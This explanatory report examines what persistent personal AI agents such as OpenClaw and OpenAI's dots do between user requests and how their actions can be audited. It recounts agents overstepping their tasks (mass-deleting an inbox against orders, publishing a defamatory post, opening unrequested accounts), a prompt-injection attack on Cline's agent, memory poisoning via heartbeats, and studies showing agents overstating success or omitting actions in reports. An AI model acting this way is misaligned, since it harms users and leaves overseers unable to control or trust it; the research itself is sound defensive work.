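# Auditing what persistent personal AI agents do between user requests

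## What do personal AI agents do between requests?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts in one person's accounts and on their devices, keeps a memory of that person, and can run without a request. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it also works between requests, reading new mail, checking a calendar or continuing an unfinished project, often while its user is asleep or busy. OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines, made the idea widely known in early 2026. OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark are commercial products of the same kind.

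A personal AI agent does much of its daily work while nobody is watching. To find out afterwards what it did, the user or someone acting for them first needs to know what triggers the agent, what steps it takes and which steps appear on screen.

### The agent loop, sessions and memory

A personal AI agent consists of a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software that does everything else. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenClaw and related agents. The software assembles a text for the model, called the context, from standing instructions, the conversation so far and notes about the user. The model responds with either a message or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something such as read a mailbox, edit a file or send a message. The software carries out the call, adds the result to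 the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

Even a simple question, such as whether anything urgent has come in, can take half a dozen rounds: the agent lists the unread messages, opens four of them, looks up a date in the calendar, and replies. The user reads only the reply. The agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, but a single call may run a script that takes many actions.

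A session is a series of turns that share one transcript. In OpenClaw, a session lasts until the user or an automatic rule resets it, such as once a day or after a period of inactivity. A model can only process a limited amount of text, so when the transcript grows too long, the software replaces the older turns with a summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent then continues from the summary and the more recent turns.

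Persistent memory is what the agent keeps after a session ends. In OpenClaw, it is a folder of plain text files, with one file for lasting knowledge and others for daily notes, facts about the owner and the agent's persona. The agent can edit all of them. It may save something because the user asked or because the model selected it as worth keeping. In some configurations, an extra model call just before compaction selects what to save from the conversation. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, describes the result as a feedback loop in which memory shapes the context of each run, and each run may rewrite the memory the next one starts from.

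OpenAI's dots start from ChatGPT's memory, which a background process revises outside any conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this process draws on many past conversations, so the memory does not depend on a note made during a chat. For example, once July is over, the process changes a planned July trip to Singapore into a past trip. Users can review a summary of the result.

In their memory paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish foreground runs, which start with a user's message, from background runs, which start with a schedule or an event. The user can follow a foreground run, answer the agent's questions and correct mistakes as they happen, but nobody is there to object during a background run. Both kinds use the same tools and the same memory, and the model processes both in the same way, because the software starts a background run with a generated prompt in place of the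 user's message.

### One heartbeat in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's main mechanism for background work is the heartbeat, a run at fixed intervals in which the agent checks whether anything needs doing. The details below come from OpenClaw's documentation as of July 2026.

A timer triggers a heartbeat every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some users of Anthropic's models. At the 30-minute interval, the agent can have up to 48 heartbeats a day, or fewer if the user restricts them to certain hours. Before calling the model, the software checks whether another job is running and, if so, postpones the heartbeat. It skips the heartbeat if the agent's checklist file exists but is empty, or if the checklist holds only timed tasks and none is due.

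If nothing prevents it, the software sends the model a short fixed prompt. The prompt tells the model to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with an agreed code word if nothing needs attention. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist in everyday language. The documentation's sample has three items: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing when a task is blocked. If the file does not exist, the heartbeat still runs and the model chooses what to do.

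The checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can rewrite when the user asks. OpenClaw also suggests a line that users can add to the heartbeat prompt so that the agent replaces a stale checklist without being asked. The agent can then change its list of unattended tasks while the user is away.

The agent then calls tools, receives results and calls more tools, as in any other run, for up to ten minutes unless the user has set a different limit. It may also write to its memory files. Heartbeats can use a different model from the one the user talks to. Because they run often, OpenClaw suggests a cheaper model as one way to save money.

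If the agent has something to report at the end of the run, it writes an alert. Otherwise, it returns the code word, and the software suppresses the reply. When the code word is at the beginning or end of a reply, the software removes it and also discards the remaining text if that text is no longer than 300 characters. This can remove a sentence or two about what the agent did. The model can also end the run with a dedicated tool call that turns notification off.

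Heartbeat alerts may not reach the user. By default, OpenClaw runs the heartbeat but doesn't send its messages to WhatsApp, Telegram or any other outside channel until the user chooses one. The chat history in OpenClaw's own web interface omits heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgments, though the underlying session transcript can still contain them.

This design makes sense because hardly anyone wants 48 messages a day saying that nothing has happened. But a user who has heard nothing since last night can't tell from the silence whether the agent skipped every run because its checklist was empty, checked the inbox every half hour and found nothing of interest, or read thirty messages, changed two memory files and then returned the code word.

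The heartbeat also runs, by default, in the same session as the user's conversation. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, point out that text the agent read in the background is therefore still in its context when the user next asks a question, and can influence the answer even though the user never saw it. A fix proposed in February 2026 would have removed the "nothing to report" turns from the transcript, but the researchers think this leaves the underlying problem in place, since background reading and conversation still share one context. Users can instead give each heartbeat a fresh session. OpenClaw recommends this mainly to save tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), because it cuts the text sent per run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000.

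### Scheduled jobs and events

A heartbeat is an open-ended check, while a scheduled job does a particular task at a particular time, such as summarizing the news at seven every weekday morning. Programmers call scheduled jobs "cron jobs", after cron, the Unix program that runs tasks at set times.

OpenClaw's list of background tasks includes isolated cron jobs, which run apart from the main conversation, but not heartbeats, which are turns in the main session. Anyone auditing the agent from that list alone will therefore miss every heartbeat, the kind of run with the vaguest instructions.

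In practice the two mix. HEARTBEAT.md can contain its own small timetable, such as an inbox check every half hour and a calendar check every two hours. A detached job can also trigger a heartbeat when it finishes, so that the main session takes the result into account.

Hosted products work similarly. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks include research tasks that search the web and the user's connected apps. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, these tasks send an alert only when something has changed. As with OpenClaw's suppressed replies, the checks run either way, but the user hears about only some of them. Events can also start tasks. On its help page about connected apps, OpenAI lists new Gmail messages, new messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. If new Gmail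 messages trigger a task, a stranger can unknowingly start a background run in the user's account by sending an email.

### Local and hosted agents

OpenClaw is usually a local agent, meaning that the transcripts, the memory files and the software that runs the loop are on a machine the user controls. The model often runs elsewhere. OpenClaw's sample configuration, for example, names an Anthropic model, and with that setup OpenClaw sends the context to a provider each time the model runs. A user with some technical skill can still read the transcripts and memory files.

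With a hosted agent, the loop runs on the provider's computers, and the user sees only what the provider's interface shows. OpenAI's dots are hosted agents. When they launched in September, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer, which its user can open at any time to see what the agent is doing. That helps a user who looks while the agent is working. Dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can also work directly on the user's laptop, so they are not purely hosted. Similarly, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run in the cloud if they need only connected tools, but OpenAI tells users in its developer documentation to keep their computer switched on for tasks that need local files.

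When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley writes that its connections to the user's apps are read-only during this time, so it cannot send messages or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. In *Dots opens up*, the reporter Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot in her phone app and then, with no further input, receiving notifications about things it had flagged. She had been sceptical but found them impressive.

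The read-only rule is a much firmer limit than anything in OpenClaw's default heartbeat, which relies on the wording of a prompt for restraint. If the rule works as described, a dot doing read-only research cannot email anybody. But the rule does not cover everything a dot does between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes an assistant that also keeps making progress on a user's project, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, notes that dots run scheduled checks. For actions that could affect an account or share information, OpenAI relies on a separate check before the action and on a monitoring system that can pause the agent. Even with read-only access, a dot can go through a mailbox. It leaves every message unchanged, which is reassuring for safety but does not help someone who later wants to know what it read.

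### What is available in December 2026

OpenAI released Dots on 29 September 2026 to subscribers of its Pro and Business Premium plans. On 2 December it added ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). The same day, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Personal subscribers must be at least 18.

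Employees at companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise may have access to a dot without anyone deciding that they should. According to OpenAI's help page, dots have been available by default since 18 November unless an administrator opts out. Ortiz instead reports a free trial until 13 January, with dots on by default from that date. OpenAI's announcement of 2 December fits the earlier date, since it describes dots as already enabled by default.

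Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. It also runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud. Riley reports that most uses are free and heavier users pay for a subscription, so a personal agent no longer requires a paid plan, at least in the United States.

Zhang and colleagues group several local agents related to OpenClaw as "Claw" systems. CoPaw writes to memory more readily than OpenClaw. PicoClaw and ZeroClaw are designed for small devices and low resource use. NanoClaw isolates the agent in a container, a walled-off part of the computer, and IronClaw encrypts its local storage. The systems share persistent memory, tool calls and a connection to messaging apps, and the researchers found the same heartbeat pattern across them.

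### Why users seldom see the steps

Users hear nothing about some runs because the notification is suppressed. Even when the agent does report, other design choices hide its steps. In their memory paper, Zhang and colleagues use the term "execution opacity". The chat window shows the agent's messages but not its intermediate reasoning, tool calls or their results. Developers of these frameworks treat it as a bug when this material leaks into the chat. Some products have a setting that shows tool activity, but the user has to find it and turn it on, and it suits people who already know what a tool call is.

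Users can in principle inspect an agent's memory. In OpenClaw, this takes a text editor and some knowledge of where the files are. If a product keeps memory in a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that the software can find similar ones, reading it may require special queries. The messaging interface does not display either kind of memory, and Zhang and colleagues assume in their security analysis that users do not routinely check it. They base this assumption on how the products work and on typical usage, and did not survey users. The assumption is plausible, since people use such agents to have less to attend to.

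The user sees everything the agent writes in ordinary language, including its remarks before and after using a tool, its status reports and its questions. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a real check, because training favours models that tell the user what they are doing, and a user who reads that the agent has just saved something to memory can object. But these messages are the agent's own account and cover only what it happened to mention.

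Showing everything would make the list hard to review. If each of 48 daily heartbeats made five tool calls, the list would grow by 240 entries a day, or nearly 1,700 a week, not counting anything the user had asked for. Most of those entries would record that the inbox contained nothing urgent.

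## What have agents done without telling their users?

The entries worth finding in such a long list are the few undisclosed side actions, which go beyond the user's task and which no message to the user mentions. It isn't always obvious where a task ends. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes an agent that Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, used to get his clothes to the dry cleaner. The agent emailed the cleaner, arranged a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told Greenstein when it was done. Greenstein recounts this as a success, and checking the camera was a sensible way to do the job. But another user might object to an agent opening a camera for an errand, and wouldn't learn about it from a message saying only that the clothes had gone.

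Undisclosed side actions have four possible origins. The agent may overstep its task without outside influence. Text it reads, such as an email or a web page, may steer it. An add-on may do something besides its advertised job. The provider may collect or share data that passes through the agent.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what caused the undisclosed action. Comparing the user's instructions with the agent's tool calls can reveal that the agent overstepped. To tell whether something steered the agent, the auditor needs to see what it read beforehand. An add-on's code can do more than the tool call that started it shows, and a provider can copy data on its own computers, where the user cannot look.

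### Agents that overstep their task

Three incidents involving OpenClaw became public in February 2026. The best known happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her agent ran on a Mac mini and was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026) reports that she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and to do nothing until she said so. The agent began deleting messages. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (2026) reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, before running to the Mac mini and ending the processes by hand. Windows Central puts the damage at hundreds of emails, while Goldman puts it at the entire inbox.

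Yue had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost her instruction during compaction. This is plausible, because she had given the instruction in the chat and not in a file that the software reloads. She had also deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's files, and said she had not worked out whether she had missed one. When she questioned the agent afterwards, it acknowledged breaking her instruction and said it had saved a permanent rule to its memory.

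Yue was watching and found out immediately, so the agent's overstep was hardly hidden. The same overstep could happen in a long background run. Once compaction has removed the instruction to ask first, nothing in the agent's context indicates that the user needs to know about a deletion.

An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls the post a defamatory rant of 1,100 words.

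The agent's owner came forward anonymously some days later. They had asked the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They had also told it to schedule its own recurring jobs for almost everything, and to blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it mentioned a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said in a statement on The Shamblog that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went online.

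The attack therefore appeared in the place the owner had chosen for progress reports. Shambaugh learned of it from the link in the agent's reply. The owner says the agent later sent them messages about the negative feedback, and that they replied only that it "should act more professional". The owner does not say when this exchange happened. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

Shambaugh reconstructed part of what happened from GitHub's record of the account's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. This pattern shows that software was doing the work, but the owner could have sent instructions at any point without GitHub recording them. Shambaugh considers the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or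 approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He notes that no activity logs are available beyond the agent's actions on GitHub.

The agent's personality file contains the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which may have contributed to the attack, but the owner does not know when either line was added or last changed. The agent could edit the file, which included an instruction to notify the user of any change. While the owner was still unknown, Shambaugh publicly asked to see the file's history, because it could have shown whether the agent had rewritten its own instructions.

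Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, gave his agent a vaguer task. According to an AFP report, The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), he wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do and told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo said that he was looking for love but that the profile did not show who he really was. The report gives no details of how he found out or how long it took. A dating site is arguably one of the "other platforms", so an auditor would need both Luo's exact instruction and a record of the sign-up to judge whether the agent had overstepped.

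AFP also found that one of the most popular profiles on MoltMatch used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, without her consent. Chong had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account, which would make this ordinary human misuse. Even so, someone in Chong's position has no agent to inspect and must depend on records held by the site or the agent's user.

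An agent can also drift from its task in small steps. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) describes an experiment by Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, which works on authentication for agents. Botero suggested that his OpenClaw agent try to get a government job. It needed a web domain, so he lent it money on a virtual card with a limited budget and asked to be repaid. The agent then applied for other jobs, created a Hotmail account and a LinkedIn profile for itself, and completed a trial assignment for a company that sells menopause supplements. Looking for paid work is a reasonable response to a debt, but Botero had not asked for most of those applications.

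### Outside content that steers an agent

An agent may also act on a stranger's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. Krebs on Security (2026) reports such an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its developers used an AI agent to sort incoming issue reports, and anyone could start the agent by filing one. On 28 January, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. That update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

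In this case the attacker steered the developers' agent, and a routine update then put OpenClaw on users' computers. A user who found it there could trace it to Cline, but their computer would have no record of the issue report that started the attack.

Attackers sometimes don't need to influence the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Krebs on Security quotes his warning that an intruder with access to one could read months of private messages, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and remove or change the agent's replies before the owner saw them. The owner could then no longer rely on the chat window to show what the agent had written.

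### The heartbeat study

Ordinary false information can influence an agent that reads it in the background, even without an injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their heartbeat paper of March 2026. In their example, an agent checks its user's email and finds a message, apparently from a coworker, recommending a certain version of a program. The user never reads the message. Days later, the user asks the agent to install the program, and the agent chooses that version.

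The researchers divide this process into exposure, memory and behaviour. The agent encounters a false claim during a heartbeat. The claim stays in the session that the heartbeat shares with the user's conversation, and the agent may also copy it into its long-term memory files. Later, the claim affects an answer or an action. If the agent had searched the web at the user's request, it would probably have given a source the user could check. A claim from memory can look like the agent's own knowledge, an effect the researchers call source laundering.

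Any channel that an agent monitors could carry a false claim. Zhang and colleagues judged that false claims could do the most damage through email and workplace chat, but were easiest to spread unnoticed on social platforms. These ratings are worst-case assumptions rather than measurements. For their experiments, they built MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook based on its open-source code, so that they could control every post and comment without exposing real users' agents to false claims.

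They ran five OpenClaw agents with the same tools and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but different personas: cheerful, bold, curious, wise and sceptical. The agents faced nine scenarios in three domains:

- **Software security:** a post recommended a version of a real software package with a known vulnerability.
- **Finance:** a post promoted one of two fictional cryptocurrency services and left out a flaw in its design.
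- **Academic references:** a discussion cited papers that did not exist, with plausible authors and publication details.

After the agent read the post during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a related task. They counted it as misled if it recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk, or used a fabricated reference. Another instance of Haiku 4.5 classified the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

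The first experiment tested the agent immediately, in the same session. The researchers varied whether a forum moderator had written the post and whether all the comments agreed with it. Agreement had the larger effect, which is worrying because an attacker can fake it with a few extra accounts. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed, the bold agent acted on the false claim in 61% of tests, the highest overall rate for any persona. The sceptical agent did so in 17%, and the average across all five was about 47%. Giving the agents a web search tool reduced the average only to about 44%. Searching was optional, and some agents searched but still trusted the post.

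The second experiment tested whether the claim would carry over into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated work, and the user then asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers varied this request from a casual remark to an explicit instruction to review the session and save useful findings to the main memory file. They then started a new session and gave the agent the related task. A third experiment repeated the procedure with a more realistic feed, in which only one of 20 posts was false.

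These are the average results without web search:

| How the user asked the agent to save | One post: claim saved | One post: misled later | Feed of 20: claim saved | Feed of 20: misled later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction naming the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

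The highest figures, with agents saving the false claim 91% of the time and being misled by it in a later session 76% of the time, come from the conditions most favourable to an attacker. The heartbeat led the agent directly to the false post, every comment endorsed it, and the user gave the strongest instruction to save. With web search, the 76% fell to 42%. In the mixed feed, the agents saved the claim at most 29% of the time and acted on it at most 18% of the time. The samples are also small. The percentages match 45 runs per condition, one for each combination of agent and scenario, so 18% would be eight runs.

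No agent saved a false claim unless the user asked it to save something. But a user who asks an agent to note anything interesting from the day probably means their own conversation, and may not know that the session also contains a forum post from a heartbeat. The experiments counted saved claims and misled answers, but not how often the agent told the user what it had saved.

All these results come from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. Later versions include the February fix, which removes "nothing to report" turns from the transcript but leaves heartbeats in the main session by default. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with the fix, so the rates for newer versions could be lower.

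The choice of model also limits the findings, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a stronger one might question the posts more often. But OpenClaw recommends cheaper models for heartbeats, so a small model is realistic here. The false posts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular agent might do better.

### Add-ons and providers

OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills", add-ons that connect the agent to other applications. Many come from ClawHub, a public repository. Krebs on Security reports that O'Reilly showed in an experiment how easily someone could distribute a malicious skill through ClawHub. This was a demonstration, not an attack on unsuspecting users. Because users install skills deliberately and agents then use them for ordinary work, a call to a malicious skill may look routine. Browser extensions have caused similar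 problems for years.

Data collection by the provider would be even harder to notice. The provider already receives what the agent reads, so it could keep or share the contents of a mailbox without any extra tool call, and the activity log would look the same. The Shamblog reports that MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything. The incidents involving Yue, Shambaugh, Luo and Cline are not evidence for or against misconduct by a provider, because nobody in those cases examined what the providers did with the data.

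### How often does this happen?

No one has measured how often consumer agents take undisclosed side actions. The known cases became public because someone noticed and had a way to publicize them. Yue posted about her own mistake, Shambaugh wrote about the attack on his blog, and a news agency interviewed Luo.

Incident databases have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers Yue's case using a single press report, and its editors created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event. Counts of such entries reflect press coverage more than agent behavior, and they cannot include actions that nobody noticed.

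These cases also don't show that OpenClaw is riskier than hosted products, because users of hosted agents have less to inspect. Fewer reports from them could mean that their agents take fewer side actions or that users discover fewer of them.

Outside consumer products, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July incident in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed the agents' activity from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided.

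The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Even a basic estimate of how often this happens with consumer agents would require complete activity logs from a sample of users and every message their agents sent them. Researchers could then count the actions that went beyond the user's request and that the agent never reported.

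## Can the agent's own summary be relied on?

Most people will learn what their agent did in the background from the agent's own summary. The model writes this summary at the end of a run, the same way it writes any other reply. The software around the model writes the activity log, adding an entry whenever it carries out a tool call. If the agent sent an email, the log has an entry for it, but the summary mentions it only if the model includes it. No step in the agent loop checks the summary against the tool calls. Logs also have gaps, but these come from what their designers chose to record, not from what the model wrote.

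Users read the self-report because it is short, in everyday language and already in the chat. Even people who could read the log tend not to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which seventeen software developers described supervising their agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. People who use an agent for household tasks, such as sorting the family's mail, are unlikely to check more thoroughly.

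### How much the summary leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a coding agent's work its final message covers. Their data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code, on their own projects. The collection has 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. A language model divided the last message of each session into separate claims, for example that the agent had edited a file or that all tests passed. A set of rules then matched claims to tool calls in the log, and a language model handled the claims that the rules could not place. No claim could match more than one call. The researchers defined omission as the share of calls that no claim matched:

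omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by at least one claim ÷ all tool calls in the log)

The score is the fraction of tool calls that the agent's report leaves out. The mean over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one call in eleven.

Much of this omission follows from the brevity of the reports. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report contained four claims. Four claims can match at most four calls, so omission in such a session is at least 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, even if every claim is true and each refers to a different call. If only three claims find a match, omission is 1 − 3/59, or 0.949, which is also the median the researchers measured. The mean is lower because some sessions were short, so a few claims covered more of the log.

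The one-call limit also makes reports look less informative than they are. If an agent archives 40 newsletters with 40 tool calls and tells its user that it archived 40 newsletters, the formula counts one call as mentioned and 39 as omitted, even though the user knows about all of them.

The researchers also gave a model only the final message and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored this list against the real log using F1, which is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. The mean score was 0.202, and they conclude from this that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. Brevity limits this score too. A list of four correct actions would score about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, and the median score was 0.143.

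Thin reports are normal, so a user can't tell from one that something went wrong. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

Many of the agents also stated a plan before they started. In 2,327 sessions, the researchers could compare the order of actions in the plan, the log and the report. In the median session, the report matched the plan and the log equally well. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. In sessions where agents dropped much of their plan, the reports could have been closer to either the plan or the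 log, and they were closer to the plan.

An OpenClaw agent starts each heartbeat with something like a plan, the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If personal agents behave like these coding agents, an agent's report that it checked the inbox and calendar this morning may be based more on the checklist than on its tool calls.

### How often the summary is wrong

A report can also contain false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count these too, but their method failed validation. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim that their rules could not classify. When they judged 99 of those claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, they accepted 36%, while the model had accepted 67%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.185.

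Most of the disagreements favoured the agent. The model classed 37 claims as supported that the human coding classed as unsupported, and the reverse happened only seven times. The model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims is therefore probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. The omission figures rely on some of the same matching. If the model errs in the agent's favour there too, it will count some unmentioned calls as mentioned, and the figures will understate omission.

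In one hand-checked example, an agent wrote that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request, but the log contained no command that would create one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) manually checked a sample of 435 reports. The reports also came from SWE-chat, so the results cover the same population of developers. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool calls before it, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

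By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because claims the researchers could not settle did not count against the agent.

Yang and colleagues studied the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check referred to the old version. Users may notice a false "done" more easily than a faulty explanation, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenged.

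These agents had done real work, and their reports mixed true statements with false ones, which makes spot checks less reassuring. A user who checked only whether the tests had passed would have found that claim true and missed the false claim about delivery.

The researchers built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work behind it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record, and returns a judgment with supporting evidence. Its instructions direct it to the kinds of error that appeared in the 339 claims. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model access to the same records with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

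They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the hand-checked reports:

| Measure | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector is a useful first filter, although it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It needs a record of the agent's work, which an OpenClaw user could supply from the transcript, but a user who has only a chat message cannot use it. It also starts from the claims in the agent's report, so it cannot find actions the agent never mentioned, and finding those requires searching the log itself.

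### Why omissions matter more in the background

Omissions in an agent's summary are harder for the user to catch than false statements. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a hotel booking, the user can look up the booking, but if it leaves an action out, the user has nothing to look up. Omissions are especially hard to notice after a background run, because the user may not know that the agent did anything at all. After a foreground run, the user still knows what they asked for and may notice that the answer doesn't cover it.

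OpenClaw's silent heartbeats are the extreme case of omission. The agent returns a code word meaning "nothing to report" and the user receives no claims, so omission is exactly 1 regardless of what the agent did beforehand. The agent has still said nothing false, unless something did need the user's attention.

Reducing omission, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define it, is still a poor goal for improving reports, because it gives every tool call the same weight. If a background run makes 58 calls that read mail and one that forwards a message to a stranger, a report that mentions four of the reads scores 0.93 for omission, and so does a report that mentions three reads and the forwarded message. The user needs to know about the forwarded message but could do without the reads. In SWE-chat, only 0.3% of tool calls matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder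 and its contents. The researchers give one omission rate for all calls, so their results do not show whether agents were more likely to mention these commands.

Efforts to reduce false statements could make omissions worse. Yang and colleagues point out that if training rewards a model only for avoiding false claims, the model can earn the reward by claiming less. They suggest also penalizing reports so cautious that they leave out real progress. A similar rule for personal agents would have to penalize omitting actions the user would want to know about, and someone would first have to decide which actions those are.

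False statements remain a problem when the agent runs in the background, especially when it saves them. An agent that wrongly notes in its daily file that it has paid a bill may not pay it at the next heartbeat. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about coding agents that resume a long task from an earlier agent's progress notes.

### Agents that handle mail and errands

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where the user can open the changed files or rerun the tests. Research on agents that handle mail and calendars is scarcer and mostly concerns false claims of success.

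*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed agents in AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. The agents recorded whether they had succeeded, and the simulation checked the result independently. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success in 75.8%. The models date from around 2024, and the figure excludes two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished.

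Newer models did better in simulated customer service, but they still claimed success in 45% to 48% of the airline and retail tasks they failed. Most runs succeeded, and about 6% of all 9,876 customer-service runs ended in a false claim of success. The rate varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system, false claims of success made up only 3% of failures. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage such claims, but cautions that the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, agents' reports on background runs are less likely to be honest, because nobody is there to check.

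*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to the products people now use. Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, ran assistants in a simulated world of inboxes and businesses. Eight of the email tasks tested whether an assistant would make a false or unsourced claim to its user, such as saying it had placed an order when it had not. OpenClaw did so in 4 of 23 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same tools as Fo but only basic instructions, did so in 4 of 22 and 5 of 22 runs respectively.

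Fo made no such claim in 20 runs. However, Wajo was testing its own product on tasks it had written, and the samples were small. The researchers calculate that Fo's true rate on these tasks could be as high as 14%. The tasks were also designed to trap assistants, so the rates for ordinary errands may be lower for all of them.

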